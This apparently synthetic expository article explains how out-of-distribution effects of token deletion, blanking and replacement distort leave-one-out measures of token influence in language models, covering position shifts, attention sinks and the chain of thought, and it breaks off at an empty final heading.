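# Out-of-distribution artifacts in perturbation measurements of token influence

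## What a measured token influence is

Token influence is how much a language model's output depends on one input token (a word or a fragment of a word), given a specified way of changing that token. People who work with language models want to know it so they can find the retrieved document behind an answer, cut a prompt that has grown too long, or trace a manipulated passage. The direct way to measure it is to remove the token, run the model again and record how the output changes. Researchers often treat this measured influence as the ground truth for scoring predictions, which are estimates of token influence that a theory or a fast method makes without running the experiment.

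The term "ground truth" is conventional but somewhat overstated. Removing a token usually leaves an out-of-distribution input, unlike those the model was trained on. Some of the measured effect may therefore be an artifact, meaning that it comes from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the token's information.

### From text to a next-token probability

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In "The film was great, I really liked it", each word and the comma would typically be separate tokens. The model stores an embedding for each vocabulary entry, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Models represent word order separately. Some add a position vector to each embedding, while others modify attention instead. ALiBi lowers the attention between two tokens in proportion to their distance, and rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates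 the vectors that attention compares.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention assigns every position a set of weights over the positions it may draw on. The weights sum to one and determine how much each position's vector contributes to the current one. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process as a residual stream, in which each layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so a token's own content persists alongside what attention adds.

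After the last layer the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit $z_w$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

In an autoregressive model such as GPT, $p_w$ is the next-token probability. Developers train such a model to predict each token from the ones before it, and a causal mask blocks attention to later tokens. To train a masked model such as BERT, developers replace some tokens with a special mask token, and the model predicts the originals from the words on both sides. Text with gaps is therefore ordinary input for a masked model but may be very unlike what an autoregressive model saw in training.

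### The leave-one-out formula

Leave-one-out measures each token's influence by removing that token alone. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on text $x$, and $x^{(-j)}$ for the same text with token $j$ altered. The influence of token $j$ is the distance between the two outputs:

$$I_j = d\left(f(x),\, f(x^{(-j)})\right)$$

For prompts, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) lets $f$ be any fixed measurement that returns a single number, such as the log-probability of the response the model gave to the full prompt. Measuring the influence of every token in a prompt of $n$ tokens then takes $n$ extra runs of the model. These extra runs are the main reason to predict influence instead of measuring it. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) reports that measuring every token's influence in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, took 4.4 seconds per prompt, while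 a common attention-based prediction took a tenth of a millisecond.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, reviewed 26 explanation methods and found that three choices define each one: how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the feature's influence. Leave-one-out specifies only the third, and the analyst still has to decide on several details before measuring anything.

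Measuring a token's influence requires choosing which model output to compare before and after the text is altered. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in the logit of the token the model predicted for the intact text, even if the altered text would favour another token. A single logit has no absolute scale, because adding the same constant to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a logit can change when the prediction does not. The margin, which is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, avoids this problem. It also addresses the narrower question of why the model favours one answer over the other. Ferrando and colleagues recommend this narrower question because the probability of a single word mixes grammar, meaning and competition from synonyms. Jin and colleagues used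 a margin for synthetic retrieval tasks and the answer's log-probability for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One can also compare whole distributions, for example by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

The choice among these outputs affects how influential a token appears. Suppose only two answers are possible and removing a token lowers the margin by 1.2. If the margin started at 4.0, the probability of the favoured answer falls from 98 to 94 percent. If it started at 0.5, the probability falls from 62 to 33 percent. The measured influence is therefore the same in both cases if the output is the margin, but far larger in the second if it is the probability.

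Measured influence can be signed or absolute. An absolute change gives the same score to a word that supported the answer and a word that opposed it equally. This choice affects how good a prediction looks. The method that Jin and colleagues propose correlated at 0.52 to 0.68 with the absolute effects of replacing tokens, and at 0.29 to 0.47 with the signed effects.

Influence can also be measured for units larger than a token. Tokenizers split rare words into fragments that mean little alone, so an analyst may prefer to remove whole words. The method of Liaw and colleagues extends to any division of the prompt into groups of tokens. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies leave-one-out to whole components of an AI agent's trajectory, the record of its work, and scores each component by the signed change in the average log-probability of the behaviour under study.

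Finally, the measurement may concern one text or many. Herasimchyk and colleagues study where in the context influence falls, whatever the words happen to be. They average the raw scores at each position over about a thousand texts and scale the averages to sum to one, which gives an influence profile:

$$q(j) = \frac{\text{mean of } I_j \text{ over texts}}{\sum_k \text{mean of } I_k \text{ over texts}}$$

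Because the scores are averaged before they are scaled, texts with large raw scores count for more. A profile also contains no information about individual words, so a theory could match it closely and still rank the tokens wrongly in every text.

### Gradient influence

Gradient influence needs no altered input. It is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to a token's embedding $e_j$:

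$$g_j = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial e_j} \right\rVert$$

One backward pass through the network gives the influence of every token on a chosen output. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) defines separate versions of the measure for the logit of one token, the full predictive distribution and the model's uncertainty.

The drawback of gradient influence is that a derivative describes the response to a vanishingly small change, whereas removing a word is a large one. The derivative predicts the effect of removal only to the extent that the output changes in proportion to the input along the way. With a softmax over two possible answers, the slope of the probability with respect to the margin is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.018 at a margin of 4.0. A confident model can therefore show small gradients for all its tokens, including one whose removal would overturn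 the answer. Interpretability researchers call this saturation. Gradient influence is therefore a different quantity from leave-one-out influence, and a poor candidate for an artifact-free version of it.

### One sentence under three removal operations

A removal operation is the rule for taking a token's content away. Deletion takes the token out and closes the gap. Blanking, or blank-out, sets the token's embedding to zero but keeps its position. Replacement puts another token in its place. Suppose an autoregressive model receives "The film was great, I really liked it" with a request for a one-word verdict. The output is the margin of "positive" over "negative", which is 4.0 for the intact sentence. The scores below are invented. They give the absolute change in that margin and omit the comma.

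| Word | Deletion | Blanking | Replacement (new word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 (This) |
| film | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 (book) |
| was | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 (is) |
| great | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 (dull) |
| I | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 (We) |
| really | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 (quite) |
| liked | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.5 (watched) |
| it | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 (that) |

Deletion ranks "liked" first, possibly in part because it leaves the broken clause "I really it". Blanking ranks "great" first and, oddly, "The" second. If blanking "The" raised the margin, a signed score would rank the word last instead of second. Replacement gives "great" by far the largest score, but substituting "dull" adds a complaint as well as removing praise.

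Spearman's rank correlation measures this disagreement. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Here, deletion and blanking correlate at 0.07, deletion and replacement at 0.62, and blanking and replacement at 0.43. A prediction's score therefore depends on which perturbation it is compared with. One that reproduced the replacement column exactly would score 0.62 against deletion but only 0.43 against blanking.

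The sentence also praises the film twice, which limits all three columns. Removing either "great" or "liked" leaves the other to convey the verdict, so each word scores lower than it would if it were the only praise. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) uses an almost identical sentence to show how a redundant cue can hide the importance of a removed word. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging a word's effect over many subsets of the other words, but they require many more runs on heavily altered text.

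### How scoring against perturbations became usual

Attention weights look like a natural prediction of token influence because the model already computes one for each token and they sum to one. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. For each text, Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time and measured the total variation distance between the outputs before and after. They compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order.

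The average τ was low, ranging from 0.05, for one class in a task that sorts hockey posts from baseball posts, to 0.44 on several others. It was 0.34 and 0.33 for the two classes of short film-review sentences, and 0.30 and 0.31 for longer reviews. Jain and Wallace conceded that noise could depress τ, because long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is close to random. They reasonably replied that on most datasets leave-one-out agreed clearly better with gradients than with attention, and that attention agreed with leave-one-out much better in a simple model that only averages word vectors, even though noise would have lowered those figures too.

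Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) also warned against treating leave-one-out or gradients as "ground truth". Madsen and colleagues later argued that unless the reference measure is known to be right, neither a high nor a low correlation with it can settle whether attention is right. A reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), criticized a second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace substituted different attention weights and found the output nearly unchanged. The substitution detached the weights from the parameters that compute them, so the network may never produce such weights on any real text. This objection resembles the one against out-of-distribution inputs.

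*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) extended the comparison to transformers, where stacked layers add a difficulty. By the upper layers, each position's vector already mixes content from many tokens, so attention to position $j$ is no longer the same as attention to token $j$. The paper's remedy, attention rollout, averages each layer's attention matrix over its heads, averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices across all layers. In the final matrix, the entry linking an input token to an output position is the sum of all routes between them through the layers, each weighted by the product of its attention weights. This entry is the prediction of the token's influence.

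They trained a six-layer model to predict whether a sentence's missing verb should be singular or plural, and scored each prediction on 2,000 test sentences. At the last layer, the mean Spearman correlation with the perturbation scores was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, a variant that treats the weights as pipe capacities, reached 0.70. The gain is large, but the setting is narrow. Rollout's standard deviation was 0.24, so many sentences fell well below the average. On DistilBERT, a compact masked model tuned for sentiment, rollout's correlation with gradient influence was only 0.13.

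The name "blank-out" can mislead. Abnar and Zuidema, who used it, replaced each token with the vocabulary's unknown-word token. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite them for the method but set the embedding to zero, so correlations with blank-out in the two papers are based on different removal operations.

Abnar and Zuidema expected problems with rollout in autoregressive models, because the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the output and so inflates their scores. Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations between rollout and replacement effects in current autoregressive models, ranging from −0.03 to 0.32 depending on the task. Other researchers still use attention weights but don't combine them with a fixed formula. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that attention heads play different roles, which a plain average ignores. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance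 of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trains a small network on attention patterns to predict how likely an answer remains after tokens are deleted, and reports a correlation of 0.88 on held-out mathematics problems. A network trained this way learns to reproduce the effects of deletion, including any artifacts.

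## Deciding which question the measurement should answer

Whether a prediction should reproduce artifacts depends on what the prediction is for. An engineer who plans to delete tokens from prompts needs to know how deletion changes the output, whatever the reason, but an auditor who wants to know which words led the model to its answer doesn't need to know how the model responds to a sentence broken by deletion.

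### Response, reliance and information in the data

In the invented film review, deleting "liked" changed the margin by 1.2. Researchers read such a number as the answer to at least three different questions.

One question concerns the *response to the edit*, meaning how this model's output changes when someone makes this particular change to this text. For this question, 1.2 is the answer. The suitable removal operation is whichever edit the person has in mind, such as deletion for work on shortening prompts or replacement for a study of word-swapping attacks.

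Another question concerns *reliance*, or how much the model used the information in "liked" when it processed the intact sentence. The two outputs alone can't answer this, because the figure of 1.2 measures reliance only if removing that information is the only change that affects the model. This favours operations that keep the input familiar to the model, such as substituting a plausible word, or using a mask token if the model's training included similar masked text.

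One can also ask about *information in the data*, meaning how much the word helps any model that could learn from such reviews to predict whether a review is positive. This is a property of the dataset. Remove-and-retrain suits this question because a new model can use whatever clues the remaining words offer.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) separated a model's reliance on a feature from the information that feature carries in the data, using tables of numbers instead of text. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then computed Shapley values for these features and for body mass index, which the model did not use. Body mass index received no credit when they filled in missing features independently of the known ones (the "interventional" approach). It received some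 when they filled in values that tend to accompany the known ones (the "observational" approach), because it correlates with features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues recommend choosing between interventional and observational scores based on the purpose of the explanation. They simulated loan applicants who wanted to lower their predicted risk of default. Changing the features that the interventional scores ranked highest lowered that risk far more than changing those that the observational scores ranked highest. In another simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, and the observational scores identified more of those 40 genes.

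The choice is harder for text because neighbouring words tightly constrain each other. A generator that fills the gap in "The film was great, I really ___ it" will mostly return "liked", "loved" or "enjoyed". The measured model's output then hardly changes, so the score understates any reliance on the word. A word drawn without regard to context might give "I really Tuesday it", which is no more familiar to the model than the gap that deletion leaves. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the equivalent choice for Shapley values a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Reliance is the hardest of these quantities to measure, and most of the dispute over out-of-distribution inputs is about it.

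### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

The best-known statement of the problem comes from research on images. A common way to test an importance method is to remove the features it ranks highest and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy could fall either because the removed features were informative or because the altered images are so unlike the training images that the model fails on them regardless. The second can happen when a grey patch replaces the features, because a model treats the patch as uninformative only if it has learned to.

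Hooker and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on clean images fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent. Therefore, only about 13 of the 76 percentage points the original network lost reflect information that the retrained networks did not recover.

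Some of the other 63 points could reflect the original network's real reliance on the removed pixels rather than an artifact, because the new networks may succeed by using clues that the original did not use. The proportion is also weak evidence about leave-one-out on text, which removes one token rather than nine-tenths of the input.

In the same paper, Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an artificial dataset of 16 features. Only four contain any signal about the label, and all 16 share a much larger noise term. They fitted a linear model and removed the 12 features without signal first. Accuracy fell quickly when they did not retrain the model, but when they did, it held steady until they began removing the features with signal. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly scored a worthless ranking as good.

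Yet a least-squares model has good reason to use the signal-free features, because they let it estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing them hurts this particular model, whereas a retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the four features that remain. The quick fall was a fair indication that the original model relied on the signal-free features, and retraining correctly showed that a new model could do without them.

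Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the importance scores. They argue that if accuracy still drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. In the NeurIPS reviews of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a reviewer challenged this approach with the example of digit images that have a mark in the corner identifying the digit. If a model uses only the mark, an importance method that highlights the corner is right about that model. But a network retrained without the corner can use the digit itself, so its accuracy barely drops and the method scores badly.

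*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) nonetheless calls retraining one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation describes a model's own workings, because it controls for distribution shift. It does, but the corner mark shows that retraining can still give the wrong answer about what the model relies on.

### The objection from a single fixed model

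*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that when someone replaces features in a trained model's input and the output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. Whether the output would have changed as much if the altered input had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

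This answers the question for the response to the edit, but not for reliance. An edit removes meaning and makes the input unusual, among other effects, and we can investigate which effect changed the output by trying other edits on the same model, without imagining another model. In the invented scores for the film review, blanking "The" changed the margin by 0.9, while replacing it with "This" changed it by 0.1. If a real model behaved like that, the gap would suggest that the zeroed embedding mattered more than the missing article.

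Hase and colleagues give a stronger reason to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, based on what people expect of an explanation. They use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "social misalignment" for cases where an explanation conveys a different kind of information than people think it does. People expect an importance score to show how the model learned to treat a word as evidence. This is reasonable for familiar inputs, where the training data largely determine the outputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the data have little influence, and the outputs depend much more on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model prior, the tendencies a model has before it learns from the data. A score computed from those outputs therefore partly reflects the seed and the prior.

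### A classifier whose scores all depend on f(MASK)

Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary as positive or negative. To score a word $w$, the analyst replaces it with the mask token and records how much confidence the model loses in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$s(w) = f(w)_{\hat{y}} - f(\text{MASK})_{\hat{y}}$$

Each text has only one word, so masking it always produces the same text, and every score contains the same quantity $f(\text{MASK})$. The mask token never appears in the dictionary, so no labelled example determined that value. BERT's pretraining did include mask tokens, so the value is not entirely random, but nothing in that training linked the token to a sentiment.

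Suppose two training runs with different seeds agree exactly on every word in the dictionary, but one gives the mask token a 70 percent probability of being positive and the other gives it 30 percent.

| Word | Probability of "positive", both runs | Score when f(MASK) is 0.70 | Score when f(MASK) is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| pleasant | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| dull | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
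| awful | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Negative words look important in the first run and positive words in the second. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.6, even though the models treat all four words identically.

However, the damage depends on the scoring rule. If the analyst records the signed change in the probability of "positive", $f(\text{MASK})$ shifts every score by the same amount, so both runs rank the words in the same order. This works only because the masked text is always the same. In a sentence, masking different words leaves different text, so the unwanted part of the score can vary from token to token.

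### How far outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend on accidents

The example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured similar quantities. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that a language model prompted to classify the sentiment of the string "N/A" gave "positive" a probability of 61.8 percent, and that this figure changed with the choice, order and format of the examples in the prompt. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image model that correctly detected a brain tumour but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan. They found that masking shifts predictions towards particular classes, and that a linear correction to the outputs reduced this shift in models of images, tables and text, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Much of the distortion may therefore resemble the constant shift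 in the single-word example. However, a change in how often a model predicts each class does not prove that there is an artifact, since even a well-calibrated model should predict the more common class more often when it has less evidence.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All of them scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on familiar material, but accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. This only partly supports Hase and colleagues' premise, because the copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the six broad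 categories in the unfamiliar test set, and all the sentences were fluent English with nothing removed.

Seed dependence also occurs without unfamiliar inputs. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) compared equally accurate models that differed only in their seed. They explained the models with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers and removes no tokens. When the names "John" and "James" marked the two classes, the explanations were nearly identical across models. When "John" marked one class and the other had no distinctive word, the average correlation between a model's explanation and the mean of the other models' explanations fell to around 0.7 for the unmarked class.

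Hase and colleagues' expectation is therefore too broad. Two training runs can produce models that rely on different words, and a correct measure of reliance should then give them different scores. Variation across seeds is an artifact only when the seed changes the score without changing how the model processes the original text.

### Whether a strange response is still a fact about the model

One defense of removal scores against both arguments is that a response to a strange input is still a fact about the model. Training may have left $f(\text{MASK})$ undetermined, but the finished model returns one definite value for it.

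Kumar and colleagues had already given a reason to resist this. Suppose a model's third input is always the product of the first two. Changing only the third creates a combination that cannot occur. The model's behavior on that combination may not be relevant to how it handles real cases, but the explanation will still depend on that behavior.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility experimentally. They measured comprehensiveness, the drop in a model's confidence when the tokens that an explanation highlights are removed. They then wrapped the model in a program that detects whether a text is intact. The program passes intact texts to the original model, but when it detects that the highlighted tokens are missing, it sets the confidence in the original answer to zero.

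On film reviews, comprehensiveness for attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed the same. The score for randomly chosen tokens rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the original score for attention. The wrapped system does respond differently to edits, so the higher score is correct as a report of those responses, but it is wrong as a measure of reliance because the same network processes the intact review in the same way.

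The wrapper is a deliberate trick, and ordinary training does not give a model a detector for missing words. The experiment proves that a model's response to altered text can fail to reflect its reliance on a word, but it does not show how large this mismatch is in practice. Before the manipulation, attention-based explanations scored 0.18 and random ones scored 0.01, which suggests that responses to altered text do contain some evidence about reliance.

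### When a prediction should include the artifact

A prediction of how a model will respond to an edit should include the effect of the artifact. If a tool shortens prompts by deleting tokens, the model will run on the shortened prompt, and accuracy lost to broken grammar is as bad for the user as accuracy lost to missing facts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to describe how their own outputs would change after an input ablation, and a correct description there also includes any change the artifact causes. Such a prediction holds only for the edit it was built for.

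A prediction of how much a model relies on part of its input should exclude the artifact. Most theories that derive influence from a model's architecture or attention weights make this kind of prediction, as do tools that trace an answer to the retrieved document behind it. Scoring them against raw removal effects can penalise a correct answer. In the film review, blanking ranked "The" second of eight words. A theory that put "The" near the bottom would score worse on that word than one that happened to put it second, even if the low ranking were right.

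How much this matters depends on the model as well as the edit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced important tokens in short film reviews with a mask token and counted the results as out-of-distribution if the model found them less probable than 99 percent of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, an autoregressive model, between 93 and 99 percent of the altered reviews were out-of-distribution by this test. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, at most 0.5 percent were. The same edit can therefore be a poor guide to which tokens one model relies on and a more plausible guide for another model with the same architecture. A low count is only weak reassurance, because the test measures how probable the model finds the text, and a probable text can still be one for which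 no labelled example determined the output $f(\text{MASK})$.

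## Deleting one token at a time

Besides removing a token's information, deletion renumbers the later tokens, redistributes attention and often breaks the grammar. Any of these can change the output.

### Positions before and after

"The film was great, I really liked it" has nine tokens, counting the comma. The table gives their position indices before and after "great" is deleted, with a control in the last row.

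| | The | film | was | great | , | I | really | liked | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Deleted, gap kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In a model that adds a learned vector for each position, the deletion changes the vector added to each of the five later tokens. *PACE* (2026) explains that under rotary encoding, the positions of two tokens affect the attention between them only through the difference between their indices. "Film" and "liked" were six places apart and are now five apart, while "really" and "liked" are still neighbours. Deleting token $k$ of $n$ shortens the distance in $(k-1)(n-k)$ pairs, which is 15 of the 28 remaining pairs here and none when the token is first or last. The size of the disturbance depends on the deleted token's position, so it could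 distort an influence profile as well as individual scores.

The control in the last row deletes the token but keeps the remaining tokens' original position indices, so the distances between them don't change. If plain deletion lowers the margin by 0.8 and the control lowers it by 0.7, the shift in positions accounts for 0.1 of the drop.

Working systems use both ways of numbering. *PACE* describes software that evicts old tokens from a model's memory to save space and leaves the indices of the remaining tokens unchanged. *HERMES* (2026), a method for streaming video, renumbers the remaining video tokens to close the gaps. Eviction is comparable to deletion only in the numbering, because later tokens have already used information from the evicted token.

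The control isn't neutral either. Ordinary training text has no missing indices, and an attention head that looks one place back from the comma will find nothing there. Nor does the control stop attention from being redistributed. Attention weights sum to one, so the weight that a position gave to the deleted token $k$ must go elsewhere. In the first layer, with the gap kept, each remaining weight becomes

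$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_k}$$

A head that gave "great" a weight of 0.2 now gives every other token 1.25 times its previous weight.

### Broken sentences and broken words

Deleting some words damages grammar more than deleting others. The film review still reads normally without "really", but not without "liked". Verbs and nouns may therefore look more important than adverbs partly because deleting them more often leaves the sentence ungrammatical.

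Deleting a token causes another problem when the token is only part of a word. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into "un", "watch" and "able", deleting "un" reverses the meaning. It may also leave a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce, if it has a single token for "watchable". The analyst can rejoin the text and tokenize it again, but then the edit changes more than one token.

That side effect can be large. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured it in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences, by replacing letters with "N", the symbol for an unknown base. Sequences of 512 letters averaged 111.5 tokens when intact, 142.3 after 20 replacements and 445.9 after 300. English words may not fragment as badly, but counting the tokens before and after each edit would reveal any fragmentation.

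Unusual token sequences may do less harm than expected. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, randomly varied how intact text was split into tokens across 20 benchmarks and found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4 percent of their performance. With every character as its own token, they kept 90.8 percent. Base models, which lack this tuning, imitated the apparent misspellings, and their output became nonsensical. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that robustness also differs widely between languages and tasks. Benchmark accuracy is a coarse check, since the margin can change considerably before an answer does. Deleting whole words instead of single tokens avoids most of the problem.

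### Deleting the first token

Many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, regardless of its meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and it is often a special start token that the tokenizer places before the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that about 78 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 405B gave the start token at least 80 percent of their attention on average. They argue that the sink limits how much information mixes between tokens. A head with nothing useful to add can attend to the start token, whose contribution is small, and leave the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged.

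By the formula above, removing a token with a weight of 0.8 multiplies all the other weights by five, unless another token becomes the sink. Barbero and colleagues tested the effect of removing the start token in small models they trained. In one that always had a start token during training, removing that token cut the share of heads with a sink from 90.84 to 0.05 percent and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token used the first token of the text as its sink, and its loss was about 2.70 with or without a start token.

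Large models differ in the same way. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, measured the share of heads that gave the first token more than 30 percent of their attention. Without the start token, this share fell from 98 to 3 percent in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but only from 99 to 92 percent in Llama-3.2-3B, where the first ordinary token became the sink. They attribute sinks at the first position partly to the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. When they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, it also became a sink. Changing the first token's rotary index had little effect, so keeping the gap that a deleted token leaves in the indices would not solve this problem.

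Qwen2-7B's tokenizer adds no start token, and 82 percent of the model's heads used the first text token as a sink. In this model, deleting "The" would remove an article and move "film" into the sink's position, so the score would mix the two effects. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that open models follow no consistent practice on start tokens, so an analyst has to check each model.

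If a model's input normally begins with a start token, every run should include it. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the start token was missing. Omitting the start token could therefore inflate the measured influence of every token.

### Confidence on leftover words

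Deletion can also have too little effect. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a recurrent network's input for as long as the network's answer stayed the same. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one network correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. After they had deleted every word of the question except "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

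On this reading-comprehension task, deletion shortened the questions to 2.27 words on average. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the originals. A model's steady confidence after a deletion is therefore poor evidence that the remaining text still supports the answer.

A low leave-one-out score for a word that a person would need may still be good evidence about the model. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9, although a person could no longer tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than to leave-one-out, which would correctly give "Broncos" a low score. The passage says that the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford University and uses that phrase for no other team, so the model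 could have found the answer by matching the verb.

The later steps are harder to interpret because the scores became unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. Feng and colleagues then trained the networks further to be uncertain about shortened inputs. On the reading task, accuracy on intact questions barely changed, from 77.4 to 78.0 percent, but the shortened questions now kept 4.97 words on average. Two networks that were about equally good on intact questions thus treated the fragments differently, which supports Hase and colleagues' argument that ordinary training leaves outputs on such fragments largely undetermined.

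### Words that steer a chain of thought

Researchers now apply leave-one-out to the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, took each word a model had generated, deleted one earlier word at a time and compared the next-token distributions with and without it. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

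$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P_w \log\frac{P_w}{M_w} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q_w \log\frac{Q_w}{M_w}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when they share no possible token. Jiang and colleagues called a deleted word a pivot if removing it changed the most likely next token and the token the model had actually generated was the most likely one either before or after the deletion. They then asked the same model whether deleting the pivot would change the next word. Across four Qwen and Gemma models and three sets of questions, the models wrongly answered "no" for 10.7 to 79.7 percent of pivots.

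In one case, deleting the word "and" 17 words earlier lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4 to 8.5 percent. "Significant" became the most likely next word, at 12.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant words influence the reasoning, and they take the measurement as proof of that influence.

The measurement establishes only how the output responds to the edit. "Complete" led "significant" by 2.3 percentage points, so a small disturbance could reverse their order, and deleting a conjunction disturbs both grammar and token positions. Three of the paper's co-authors labelled 150 of the pivots that one model had dismissed and found 87 percent of them superfluous to the reasoning step. This finding can't distinguish reliance from brittleness, here meaning a tendency for the output to change after small edits regardless of what they remove. In either case, one would expect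 to find words that add no meaning but change the output when deleted. The design lacks a comparison edit that disturbs the text about as much but preserves its information.

A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Jiang and colleagues scored each prompt word by how much deleting it changed the average log-probability of the whole response. They used these scores and the model's own judgments of relevance to choose a word to suppress. When they replaced deletion with a method that leaves token positions unchanged, the procedure chose the same word on 90.3 percent of mathematics questions for one model and 92.0 percent for another, so the position shift probably has little effect on that choice.

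Suppressing the highest-scoring word without consulting the verdicts cut Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on these questions from 72.3 to 44.2 percent, whereas suppressing a random candidate left it at 73.5 percent. The highest-scoring word is therefore often one the model needs, such as a number in the problem. This partly supports the highest deletion scores, but doesn't show that the model relied on "and".

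### Deletions that flip GPT-5.2's answers

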